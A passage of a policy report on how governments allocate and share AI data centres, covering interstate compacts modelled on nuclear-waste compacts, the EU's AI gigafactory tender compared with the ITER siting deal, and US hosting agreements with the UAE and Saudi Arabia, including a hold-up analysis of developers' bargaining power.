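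The volume of waste that producers in the Midwest compact sent for disposal had also fallen, from 114,700 cubic feet in 1989 to 20,000 in 1996. The compact estimated that developing a new site would cost $105 million to $216 million. Spread over 20 years, that is $46–94 per cubic foot at the 1989 volume and $263–540 at the 1996 volume, excluding running costs.

This explains why states gave up in the late 1990s better than it explains why they missed the 1992 deadline. The Midwest compact had already expelled Michigan in 1991 for setting criteria so strict that the state could hardly find a suitable site. Illinois lost its site in 1992 after eight years of work.

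The earlier delays were due more to local opposition and to the hosts' control of licensing. GAO calls public and political opposition the underlying reason for the failures. The other members gained most of the benefit from a site, while the host took on the burden and could keep finding reasons to wait. The other members might have pushed the host to continue, but the cheaper alternatives then gave them a reason to let it stop.

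The compacts worked better for the three states that already had sites. Nevada closed Beatty at the end of 1992, Washington now limits Richland to 11 states, and South Carolina limits Barnwell to three. Shrum reports that all three host states regard the compacts as a success. They had wanted to stop taking waste from the whole country, and the right to exclude it helped them do so.

### Compacts against subsidies

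No state appears to have proposed a compact to decide where data centres go or to share the cost of powering them. The North Dakota Legislature's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026), a July survey of state bills and laws, mentions no such compact. It shows states setting their own rules on power costs, with thresholds ranging from 10 MW in South Dakota to 150 MW in Alabama.

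Legislators have proposed compacts against business subsidies, which would cover some data centre tax breaks. Farren's *An Interstate Compact to End Company-Specific Subsidies* puts state and local spending on such subsidies at an estimated $95 billion a year. Boondoggle's *One for All, and All Against Corporate Tax Breaks* counts bills in 13 states. It quotes Anna Eskamani, a Florida representative, who describes the competition as a prisoners' dilemma in which each state feels forced to offer tax breaks because the others do.

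The bills differ on when the compact would start. The version Boondoggle describes would start only once every state had joined, so a single state could block it. Under a bill summarised by BillTrack50, a Corporate Welfare Prohibition Compact would take full effect once its member states held three-fifths of the seats in both houses of Congress. That would require at least 30 states, but not necessarily Virginia, Texas or California, which together have nearly a third of the country's data centres. Michigan legislators proposed joining a compact of the same name in 2025, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 5413* (2025).

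The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Agreement to Phase Out Corporate Incentives Compact Act* (2026), a bill introduced in January, would start with only two states. A compact this small is easier to achieve but riskier for its members. In the earlier example, a data centre is worth 10 to its host and the tax break is 4. If two members stop offering the break and an outsider continues, the outsider gets the facility and gains 6, while the members gain nothing. A two-state compact makes most sense where the two are each other's main rivals. In 2019 the governors of Kansas and Missouri agreed to stop paying companies to move across the state line within the Kansas City area, and Maui Now compares their agreement to the proposed compacts.

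The definition of a subsidy matters just as much. LegiList's *A 1090* summarises New York's bill as banning company-specific incentives that members use to lure facilities from one another. The bill would probably leave most data centre incentives alone, because building a new data centre doesn't move an existing one, and a sales tax exemption open to every large data centre isn't specific to one company.

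Rhode Island's bill is broader. It bans subsidies that selectively support "a specific industry or company", and its definition of a subsidy includes tax breaks for particular classes of business, which would seem to cover a data centre exemption. Attorneys general would enforce the ban, and any taxpaying resident of a member state could sue to make them do so. In 2026, Rhode Island legislators were also considering a new tax incentive for data centres, which the compact would probably have forbidden once a second state joined.

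The bill has no rule on leaving the compact, but a member might still be able to leave. In 2023 the Supreme Court let New Jersey leave a compact with New York on policing their shared port, although that compact had no rule on leaving either.

### The PJM governors' declaration

In January 2026, the White House and the governors of the 13 states served wholly or partly by the PJM grid issued a joint Statement of Principles urging PJM to hold an emergency auction for new power plants and change its market rules (Akin Gump, *White House and Governors Call for PJM Emergency Procurement Auction*, 2026). Its aims included holding the auction by September, connecting new plants faster and limiting price rises, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Collaborate to Ensure Regional Energy Affordability*. The administration expected more than $15 billion of new generation, according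 to CBS News.

The governors' one specific promise in the statement published by the National Energy Dominance Council (2026) was to use all their available powers to have state utility commissions charge new data centres for the new capacity. Data centres would be exempt if they had arranged their own supply or agreed to cut their use when the grid was short.

The statement was not binding, as the law blog Gravel2Gavel notes, and PJM was not a party to it. Behr (2026) reports in *White House, states plunge into power market politics* that PJM's first response did not directly address the proposal. The mayor of the District of Columbia, which is also in PJM's region, did not take part.

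The governors' promise covers who pays for power plants but not which state hosts the data centres. It also leaves out transmission costs, which Maryland raised in its complaint about data centres built elsewhere. Still, the declaration shows that governors of both parties can agree on a principle for sharing costs, which would be a useful start for a compact.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

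*White House eyes data center agreements amid energy price spikes* (Cai, Plautz and Bikales, 2026) reports that a February 2026 draft of what became the Ratepayer Protection Pledge used the word "compact" for the agreement. The proposed parties were technology companies and President Trump, not states. The draft covered water, noise and traffic as well as electricity. In return, the federal government would support faster connections to the grid.

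Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the pledge on 4 March, according to the American Public Power Association. According to Trump's proclamation, *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (Federal Register, 2026), the companies will pay for new power supply and grid upgrades, negotiate separate electricity rates with utilities and states, and pay those rates whether or not they use the power.

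The promise to pay for unused power is probably the most valuable of these to a host, because it protects other customers if a data centre closes early or uses less than expected. The pledge isn't legally binding, so a state that wants to rely on this promise has to put it into a law or an electricity contract. When MultiState reviewed state legislation, California, Ohio and Utah had passed laws on data centres' energy costs, and 27 states were considering similar measures.

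A company could keep every promise in the pledge and still build all its data centres in one county.

### Clauses for a data-centre compact

States could write a single compact that covers sites, power costs and tax breaks. The table shows how the compact's main clauses might avoid the mistakes made in the waste compacts.

| Clause | Problem in the waste compacts | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
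| Choice of hosts | Other members chose Nebraska after it had joined | Fix each state's share before its legislature votes |
| Local consent | Pennsylvania's contractor held over 340 meetings without finding a volunteer | Find willing towns before fixing the shares |
| Permits | Nebraska's regulators answered to a governor who had promised to stop the site | Set deadlines, with appeals to an independent panel |
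| Payment | North Carolina received almost $80 million but never issued a licence | Hold the money until the host meets each milestone |
| Penalties | The Southeast commission had no power to fine a member | State the amounts in the compact |
| Withdrawal | North Carolina left while facing a claim for repayment | Require notice and keep past debts in force |
| Falling demand | Waste volumes fell by 75% or more in some states | Review the shares every few years |
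| Federal help | The Interior Department kept the land at Ward Valley | Get land and grid commitments before construction |

Choosing the hosts in advance seems especially useful. California and Texas agreed to host as part of their compacts, and they are the only chosen hosts where a new site obtained a licence. But Pennsylvania, whose compact also assumed from the start that it could host, couldn't find a willing town.

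The timing of payments can determine whether a host builds. In the earlier example of a facility worth 4 to each of two states, with a burden of 6 for its host, a payment of 3 from the other state gives the host a net gain of 1 if it builds. If the host receives the 3 in advance, it can refuse to build and keep all 3, so the compact would need a penalty of more than 2 to make building the better choice. If the money arrives only when the site opens, a host that refuses gets nothing, so it has a reason to build even without a penalty. The other state could still refuse to pay once the site is running, so a third party should hold the money from the beginning.

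A data-centre compact would also need a benefit to withhold from states that don't join, since their residents could still use AI that runs in a member state. Members might share tax revenue among themselves or give their own projects first claim on electricity from power plants they had jointly financed. Discriminating against non-members in the supply of electricity would probably require the consent of Congress.

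A compact could address developers' fear of a sudden moratorium by limiting pauses on projects that have already met its conditions. A new governor couldn't override that limit by executive order. But an earlier legislature's decision would then bind a governor whom voters had elected to stop data centres. One compromise would let a state pause new applications immediately but require several years' notice before it withdrew from its commitments to existing projects.

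Getting consent from Congress may take longer than building a data centre. States had formed seven waste compacts by the end of 1983, but these became effective only in January 1986. States that wanted to act sooner could start with limits on tax breaks and a common scale of payments to host towns, which they could probably agree on without Congress. They could leave wholesale power costs for a later compact.

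## Shared facilities that several countries want to host

When several countries want the same facility, they must agree on which of them gets it and what the others receive. The European Union is trying to do this with AI gigafactories, large AI data centres that companies will build and governments will support by buying computing time. Ten countries have offered to host up to seven of them. This is the fullest current attempt to allocate AI data centres among countries by agreement, but the EU has postponed the bid deadlines twice and has not yet chosen a site.

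In an older contest, only one country could host the ITER fusion reactor. France won in 2005, after the EU promised Japan contracts, research facilities and the right to propose the project's director.

### How the tender works

The organiser is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers. According to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), a complete gigafactory must have at least the computing capacity of 75,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The main steps are:

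1. States sign a joint procurement agreement and pledge money for a site on their own territory.
2. EuroHPC JU publishes the pledges with the call for bids, so companies know which countries will pay.
3. Consortia of companies, investors and public bodies choose their sites and bid.
4. Independent experts help EuroHPC JU score the bids on technical quality, finances, benefits to Europe, number of chips and the price of computing time.
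5. EuroHPC JU's governing board offers contracts to the highest-ranked bidders, as far as the EU budget allows.
6. Each winner has up to 18 months to open its first phase. Public payments start only then and continue for five years.

The last step avoids the Southeast waste compact's mistake of paying a host in advance, but the companies have to raise the money for construction themselves.

Governments take no part in the evaluation. EuroHPC JU's guidance to member states, written before the call, gives two reasons for this: fairness, and the need to show that a national government did not pick the company it pays, which matters under EU limits on state aid.

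In practice, governments can be involved in both the bidding and the selection. Spain's government and Catalonia's regional government belong to the Spanish consortium, alongside Banco Santander, Telefónica and others, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. States also have seats on EuroHPC JU's governing board, according to its *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), so they are excluded from the selection only if the board follows the experts' ranking.

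### Ten would-be hosts and eight buyers

Eighteen of the EU's 27 members have signed the procurement agreement, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. Ten of them want to host a gigafactory, and each entered one of two contests, which EuroHPC JU calls lots.

| | Lot 1: medium sites | Lot 2: large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sites available | 4 | 3 |
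| Would-be hosts | Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |
| Minimum H100 equivalents, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum H100 equivalents, second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power, second phase | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

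States must at least match the EU's funding for each site. The other eight signatories (Croatia, Estonia, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Sweden) are willing to contribute but have not offered to host.

Buying computing time at a shared facility without hosting it makes sense for a country that is short of power. Data centres already use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and a 120 MW site running constantly would use about an eighth of Estonia's. By buying, these countries avoid having to find a grid connection, but they give up the tax revenue, the construction work and the security of having the chips on their own soil.

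Nine EU members, including the Netherlands, Belgium and Austria, did not sign. A consortium needs an explicit commitment from the country where it builds, so a Dutch company's best chance of taking part is to join a bid for a site elsewhere.

At their minimum full size, the seven gigafactories together would have 930 MW of power and the computing capacity of 600,000 H100 chips. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, already has more of both. Companies may build larger sites, but they won't receive more EU money for doing so.

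### How much governments pay

The EU will pay at most 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment in either phase, and an equal contribution from the host state would bring the total to 34%. To receive the full €1 billion from the EU over both phases, a large site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment. EuroHPC JU estimates that a whole gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. A €5 billion project could get at most €850 million from the EU, even if it spent everything on equipment.

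Much of the money is also uncertain. The EU has secured €1 billion for the first phase of all seven sites. The remaining €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and has not yet been agreed by governments. A large site can therefore count on €400 million from the EU and its host, or 8–10% of its cost of €4–5 billion.

Three participants in the application process have grown sceptical of the business model, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays a report based on unnamed sources. They say few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models, and that public money covers only the AI chips. The second complaint seems exaggerated, because EuroHPC JU's guidance also counts memory, networking, racks, cooling and software as eligible costs, but not the building or general utilities.

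Some sites may be built without public funding. e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování* reports that the Czech bidder, České Radiokomunikace, is already building a data centre near Prague and will operate it even if its bid fails. An award would affect the site's size and customers more than its location. The public would still get computing time for its money, which it doesn't get from a sales tax exemption.

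### Who gets the computing time

The EU and the host state each buy a share of the computing time. The size of that share depends on what they pay and the price the consortium has offered:

share of capacity = payment ÷ (price per chip-hour × number of chips × hours)

Suppose a large site opens with the equivalent of 40,000 H100s and charges governments €2 per chip-hour, a price invented for this example. Over five years it can supply 1.75 billion chip-hours. The €400 million of public money buys 200 million of them, or 11.4% of the total. An equal split gives the host state 5.7%, the same as about 2,300 chips running constantly. The site can sell the remaining 88.6% to other customers.

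A government that hosts a gigafactory can use only a small part of it by right. For an exceptionally heavy job, such as training a very large model, the consortium promises only to make its best efforts to provide the chips in a single block. A country that wants to be able to train its own models in a crisis would need a firmer clause.

Governments have also specified the kinds of service they will buy. At medium sites, half of their initial computing time is for platforms on which researchers and developers build models, and half is for ready-made AI services. At large sites, the split is 60% to 40%. EuroHPC JU applies the 50/50 split only to the time that governments buy, and lets them adjust it. Fakti.bg instead describes it as a requirement to divide a site's computing equally between training and use, which some experts think doesn't match demand.

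States that don't host a gigafactory can buy computing time from any of the winners. According to the June presentation, governments may also resell the time they have bought. A buyer with too few users could then recover some of its money, much as a state with an unwanted quota could trade it.

Funding also brings some control. Major changes of ownership or purpose need approval from a public governance body, as does access for foreign customers who might threaten the EU's interests. The body has one member from the European Commission and one from each national authority in the contract. Large cloud companies can rent part of a gigafactory and run it largely under their own rules, but the site must screen their users too.

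### Two postponements

The EU announced the gigafactories in February 2025. An informal call for interest drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The formal call opened on 30 July 2026, more than six months later than first planned, and closes on 12 November.

In October EuroHPC JU moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, as Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports. The original deadline was still three weeks away, and companies often submit large bids at the last moment, so the lack of bids was not necessarily a sign of failure. The 77 earlier proposals were also much easier to make, since nobody had to commit billions of euros.

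The next delay came on 5 November, when EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that states could finish their budget procedures and commit their money, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). For technical reasons, it also cancelled every bid already submitted, for both sizes of site, and asked companies to resubmit.

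On 25 November, the deadline for large sites was extended to 30 December, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). El Derecho says this was to give bidders more time. Both contests were therefore still open on 3 December, with no final list of bids.

EuroHPC JU said in June that states' pledges would become binding six weeks before bids closed. If that still applies, countries that want to host medium sites have until 24 December to make their pledges binding. The tender has so far shown that countries will compete to host AI data centres, but wanting to host one doesn't guarantee that a country's parliament will pay for it or that a company will build it.

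### How Japan gave up ITER

ITER is an experimental reactor meant to show that nuclear fusion can release much more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. By the end of 2003 two candidate sites remained, Cadarache in southern France and Rokkasho in northern Japan. Russia and China supported the French site, while the United States and South Korea supported the Japanese one. Each of the six partners, counting the EU as one, needed most of the others, and they stayed deadlocked for about 18 months.

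The EU had already settled a similar contest between France and Spain. In November 2003, ministers chose Cadarache over the Spanish site, Vandellòs, and agreed to put the agency that manages Europe's share of ITER in Spain. The agency is now in Barcelona.

The EU and Japan then negotiated what the host would owe the loser before they had settled which of them would host. This made a fair bargain easier, because each might end up on either side of it. On 28 June 2005, in Moscow, the partners chose Cadarache. As the losing bidder, Japan received:

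- about 20% of the contracts to build the reactor, although it would pay only about 10% of the construction cost
- about 20% of the project's staff posts
- the right to propose the director-general
- a programme of fusion research facilities in Japan, worth about €680 million at 2005 prices, with the EU paying half

The EU, as host, took on about half the construction cost.

The EU largely kept its side of the bargain. ITER's first two directors-general, who led the project until 2015, were Japanese. Some of the new research facilities went to Rokkasho, so compensation reached the town that had lost the bid as well as Japan as a whole. Oskarshamn, the losing finalist for Sweden's waste repository, benefited similarly.

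Compensating countries with contracts can make a shared project harder to manage. Every ITER partner wanted its companies to gain experience with fusion technology, so the partners divided the work, and Europe and South Korea each make sections of the same vacuum vessel. The partners originally hoped to start the reactor in 2016 but now plan to begin research in 2034. Divided manufacturing is only one of several causes of the delay, along with design changes and the difficulty of the engineering.

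### What the loser can demand

A losing bidder can get more if the project needs its support. Suppose a reactor is worth 6 to each of two countries wherever it stands, hosting it is worth another 10, and each country pays 5 towards it. The host gains 11 and the other country gains 1. The other country is still better off than without a reactor, but it can refuse to pay until it gets a larger share. If the host gives it 5, each gains 6.

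Japan was in roughly that position. A country that loses the gigafactory contest is not, because the others can go ahead without it.

| | ITER | AI gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 1 | Up to 7 |
| Would-be hosts | 2 at the end | 10 |
| Decision | Agreement among the partners | Governing board, after an expert ranking |
| Loser's contribution | Still pays about 10% | Owes nothing for a site it didn't get |
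| Loser's access | Takes part in the research | Can buy computing time |
| Other compensation | Contracts, posts, director, research facilities | None promised |

A losing country in the EU tender keeps its money and can spend it on computing time elsewhere, so it mainly loses the local benefits of hosting. There will also be fewer losers, because only three of the ten would-be hosts will miss out if each country wins at most one site and all seven sites go ahead. EuroHPC JU's guidance mentions a possible reserve list of good bids it could fund later.

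The EU can offer seven sites because it is willing to build them fairly small. If it put all 600,000 chips in one place, only one country could host them, and the EU would probably need to compensate the other countries that wanted the site, much as it compensated Japan. The same would apply to any multinational project that needed one very large site to train the most advanced models.

### Joint bids

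Countries can also share a gigafactory by bidding together. ECO reports that Portugal and Spain have been negotiating an Iberian bid. Both are competing for the three large sites, so a joint bid would cut the number of contenders from five to four. Five firms, including Nokia and Telia, have teamed up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic gigafactory (Stan, 2026). Finland and Denmark are the only countries in that region listed as would-be hosts, so their neighbours may contribute money rather than host a main site.

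A joint bid can include one site per country, provided that at least one site will have the equivalent of 75,000 H100s when complete. Smaller sites, which EuroHPC JU calls antennas, can provide backup or share the work over fast fibre links. Antennas are a little like the research facilities Japan received, except that the partners agree on them before the award rather than offering them afterwards as compensation.

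If only one site in a joint bid is full-scale, the EU divides its money between the sites in proportion to their number of chips. For example, if one country has 40,000 chips in the first phase and the other has 10,000, the first gets €160 million of the €200 million and the second gets €40 million. If both sites are full-scale, they receive equal amounts.

This creates a large jump in funding at 75,000 chips. Suppose Spain planned 150,000 chips and Portugal 74,000. Portugal's site would get 33% of the EU money, or €264 million of the €800 million available in the second phase. If Portugal added 1,000 chips, it would get half, or €400 million. The extra €136 million is far more than 1,000 chips would cost. Dividing the money in proportion to the number of chips in every case would remove the incentive to add chips just to reach the threshold.

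### Wealth, balance and the best site

Richer countries can more easily afford the national contribution. Matching the full €1 billion for a large site would cost about 0.4% of Greece's annual economic output, but about 0.02% of Germany's. Yet Greece and Portugal entered the contest for large sites, while France chose a medium one. The EU offers the same maximum for every site in a lot, so Germany can't attract more EU money by pledging more of its own. Several states can also combine their contributions, as in EuroHPC JU's example, where one pays €120 million and another €80 million.

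Wealth can still help indirectly. Bids score higher if they offer more chips and lower prices, and companies in a rich country may find it easier to raise capital or sign up large customers. A poorer country can compete by offering power. On 26 November Portugal's government promised its bid a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes, well above the 150 MW minimum. Because grid connections take so long to get, this promise may be worth more than a slightly larger subsidy.

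Political balance may still keep out a better site. Large and medium bids compete in separate lots, so the fourth-best large bid loses even if it is better than every medium one. EuroHPC JU also expects the sites to be in at least seven countries (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). If it enforces that, a second strong bid from one country could lose to a weaker one from another.

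This probably costs little if every winner has enough power and a fast connection, since most of the money goes on chips, which cost about the same anywhere in Europe. Delay is likely to cost more. At the rate in the Carnegie Endowment's US model, a year's delay to a 150 MW data centre costs its developer about $815 million, not far below the most the EU will pay. Making an imperfect choice in early 2027 could therefore easily be better than waiting another year for a perfect one.

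### Residents and the tender

The procurement agreement commits national governments, but the towns where gigafactories would be built are not parties to it. A state's pledge covers a winning site anywhere on its territory, so a government may commit money before nearby residents know about the project. The award criteria that EuroHPC JU presented in June include energy efficiency, security of supply and benefits to Europe's AI industry, but not local consent.

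The public money buys computing time from the consortium, which few residents will use, and none of it goes to the town. At New York's recommended rate of $1 million per megawatt, a town that hosted a 150 MW site would receive $150 million. A European town would have to negotiate any such payment separately, using whatever power it has over planning permission.

If the town refuses after the award, the consortium could miss its 18-month deadline, and the national government would be under pressure to override the refusal. EuroHPC JU could reduce this risk by requiring the town's written agreement before signing a contract, much as Finland gives municipalities a veto over nuclear sites. Bidders for medium sites have until February, so they have time to start asking towns for their agreement.

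## Hosting deals between governments and how they are kept

Some countries have the land, power and money for large AI data centres but can't make the chips. The United States controls exports of the most advanced chips. Since dropping the AI diffusion rule's quotas, it has negotiated access to these chips with one government at a time. Its largest deal is with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which plans to host 5 GW of data centres in Abu Dhabi.

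A deal between governments is harder to enforce than a contract between a company and a county, because neither government has to accept the other's courts. Each can also change its terms after the other has spent money.

### The agreement with the UAE

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the campus in May 2025. The published text, the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is four paragraphs long. The United States promises to facilitate a 1 GW data centre that meets US security standards as the first part of the campus, and both governments promise to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States. The text doesn't specify how many chips the UAE will get, how the two sides would settle a dispute, or what happens if either breaks its promises.

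The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. Its pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade was not made solely in exchange for the chips, since it came before the May visit, as The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) acknowledges.

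### Who controls the computers

G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the data centres, and American companies will operate them. G42 is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser. According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the computing capacity is reserved for large US cloud companies and other approved providers, whose customers will face stricter checks.

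Because American companies operate the site, the US government has legal power over it alongside the UAE. Richardson and colleagues note that the United States, like China, has laws that compel its companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes two further safeguards. A 2024 agreement between Microsoft and G42 sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. G42 is also testing a system that uses cryptography to show American officials, in real time, who is using its US chips. This could be a strong check, but the pilot is voluntary, so G42 could presumably end it.

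Until July 2026, even American companies needed a licence for each shipment of advanced chips to the UAE. A new export rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lifted that requirement for Emirati government agencies and eight US companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. G42 and its cloud company, Core42, also qualify, but only until 6 April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" or have their approval renewed. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence.

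### How much is running

Work on the first phase, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, began in 2025. The first chips had arrived by May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). Khazna Data Centers is building the site. In August, one of its executives said that two 100 MW buildings were enclosed and that Khazna would hand over capacity to customers that year, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026).

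The embassy gives the capacity due in 2026 as 500 MW, but Khazna, Reuters and the UAE's ambassador all give 200 MW. In late October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) still forecast 200 MW by the end of the year, but said that progress on the first phase was unclear and that later phases were still only planned. If the 200 MW comes online on time, 4% of the planned campus will be running.

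At full load, the whole campus would use a quarter as much electricity as the UAE does now. State-backed companies are building a $980 million, 1 GW gas plant for data centres and a $6.1 billion solar and battery project that will supply another gigawatt around the clock. The UAE could therefore lose money if chip deliveries stop.

### Saudi Arabia's different offer

Trump announced an agreement with Saudi Arabia in the same month as the UAE's, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The July 2026 rule then put the UAE ahead, because Saudi Arabia got no similar exemption from licensing. The law firm Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template for other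 partners, according to its alert *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

Saudi Arabia has also tried to attract foreign governments and companies by offering to let foreign law govern data centres on its soil. In April 2025 it published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three kinds of hub. In a private hub, only the guest country's law would apply. In an extended hub, an operator would run computing for itself or its customers under the guest country's law. In a virtual hub, a cloud company would apply the law of each customer's chosen country. Saudi Arabia would therefore give up some of its legal powers over the sites, whereas under the UAE deal the UAE keeps its powers and the United States gets its influence from chips and American operators.

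### Data embassies

The Saudi proposal builds on the data embassy, a site on foreign territory where a country keeps data under its own legal protection. Estonia signed the first such agreement with Luxembourg in June 2017, ten years after cyberattacks showed how much it depended on digital records. Estonia now keeps copies of its population, land and business registers in a data centre at Betzdorf, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026). Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

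The treaty's protections follow the spirit of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which bars a host's officials from entering an embassy without permission and makes its premises immune from search and seizure. Luxembourg has therefore given up much of its usual power to inspect Estonia's equipment, confiscate it or obtain the data through its own courts. Luxembourg still controls the land around the building and the supply of electricity.

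Luxembourg gives up little by granting immunity to a few government databases, because they use hardly any space or power. A host that granted the same immunity to a gigawatt campus could not check what its largest electricity customer was doing.

Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that lets foreign countries apply their own law to approved cloud services there. This is quicker than negotiating a treaty with each country but probably less secure for those countries, since Bahrain can repeal the law without their consent.

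In May 2026 the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain published a framework for hosting agreements between governments. It calls for a log of every request for the guest's data, reviewed by an independent body such as a joint commission, and for protection against a surge in the host's own demand. It also calls for a documented exit plan and for encryption that gives no intermediary a key. Encryption could keep the data secret even if the host broke the agreement, but the host could still cut off the power.

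### Hold-up and the obsolescing bargain

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described how host governments demand better terms from foreign companies that have already invested, especially in mining and oil. He called this the obsolescing bargain. Before a company invests, the host needs its money and offers generous terms. Once the mine is working, the company can't move it, so the host can raise taxes or even nationalise it.

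The host's demands are limited by what it would cost the company to leave. Let S be what the developer expects to earn by staying, after running costs and any new equipment, and L what it would keep by leaving. It will stay if an extra charge X satisfies

S − X ≥ L

so the highest charge it will accept is S − L.

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on a data centre: $3 billion on the building and power equipment and $7 billion on chips. The chips last four years, as in the Carnegie model, and the building lasts 12. Each set of chips earns $8.5 billion after running costs. Ignoring interest, the developer earns $25.5 billion over 12 years and spends $24 billion, including two replacement sets of chips, for a profit of $1.5 billion.

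On opening day the developer can expect $8.5 billion from the first set of chips and a net $1.5 billion from each of the next two, or $11.5 billion in all. If it left, it could keep $5 billion of the chips' value after shipping them and waiting for another site. The host can therefore demand up to $6.5 billion more, which would turn the developer's $1.5 billion profit into a $5 billion loss.

| When the host raises its charges | S ($ billion) | L ($ billion) | Highest extra charge ($ billion) |
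|---|---|---|---|
| Opening day, if the developer could move nothing | 11.5 | 0 | 11.5 |
| Opening day, with movable chips | 11.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Year 4, before buying new chips | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Year 4, after buying new chips | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Year 8, before buying new chips | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The case in the first row is like Vernon's mine. A data centre is less exposed, because most of its cost is in equipment that the developer can move and must soon replace anyway. The developer regains some bargaining power whenever its chips wear out and loses it again when it buys more, so the best time for it to ask for new guarantees is just before each order.

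### Protecting the developer

The developer's government can reduce the host's power further by threatening to refuse new chips if the host breaks the deal. The developer could then expect only the $8.5 billion from its first set of chips, so the most the host could demand before the developer left would fall from $6.5 billion to $3.5 billion. The host would also have an empty building after four years. But cutting off chips would hurt the American developer as well, so the host may doubt that Washington would do it.

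Building in stages protects the developer most at the beginning. Suppose the developer builds the $10 billion site in five equal stages, each worth $0.5 billion to the host under the agreed terms. After the first stage, the host could demand at most $1.3 billion but would lose the $2 billion it expected from the other four. After the fourth stage, it could demand about $5.2 billion and would lose only $0.5 billion. The UAE campus is still at an early stage, so the prospect of another 4 GW gives the UAE good reason to treat the first tenants well.

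A deposit can give protection later on. The host would place money with a neutral third party and lose the money if it raised charges in breach of the agreement. In the example, the deposit would have to be $6.5 billion on opening day to deter the largest possible demand, though it could shrink as the chips aged. Emirati investments in the United States work a little like a deposit. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) describes the project as "dual investments". The US government could freeze the American half in a serious dispute, although that would alarm other foreign investors.

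A contract can also send disputes to arbitrators in a third country. Most countries have joined a 1958 convention that requires their courts to enforce arbitrators' awards, so a developer may be able to claim the host's commercial property abroad. If a host demands an extra $6.5 billion and the developer has a 60% chance of winning it all back, the host can still expect to keep $2.6 billion. Arbitration therefore works better if a losing host must pay a penalty on top of repayment. It is also better at recovering money than at saving a project, as with Nebraska's $141 million settlement, which produced no waste site.

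### When the supplier changes its terms

The UAE is the clearest case in which the supplier could demand new terms after the host has invested, a problem known as hold-up. The country has started building power plants and a very large campus, and in July 2026 the United States put an expiry date on G42's access to chips.

The condition that G42 become a US company has baffled export control experts, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). The rule doesn't define "US company", and the requirement could range from registering in an American state to selling a majority stake. If the US government insists on a sale, the UAE will have to choose between keeping ownership of its leading AI company and getting it chips.

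However, the idea may have come from the Emiratis. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that, before the rule appeared, Emirati officials had indicated that G42 planned to become an American company with mostly American owners. If so, the deadline holds G42 to its own plan. Either way, the United States can now ask for more in April, when the UAE will have spent more on the campus.

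The UAE's losses would be limited if G42's approval lapsed. The eight American companies could keep filling the buildings because their approvals have no expiry date, and G42 could apply for a licence for each shipment. But the Commerce Department issued the July rule without public comment, as export control law allows, and could change the American companies' approvals the same way. A new president might seek such a change, much as newly elected US governors have promised to pause data centres that their predecessors welcomed.

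The UAE has some leverage of its own, including its American investments and the US military bases it hosts. The two sides depend on each other in so many ways that neither would gain much from a complete break, but either could still make smaller demands.

### The attacks of 2026

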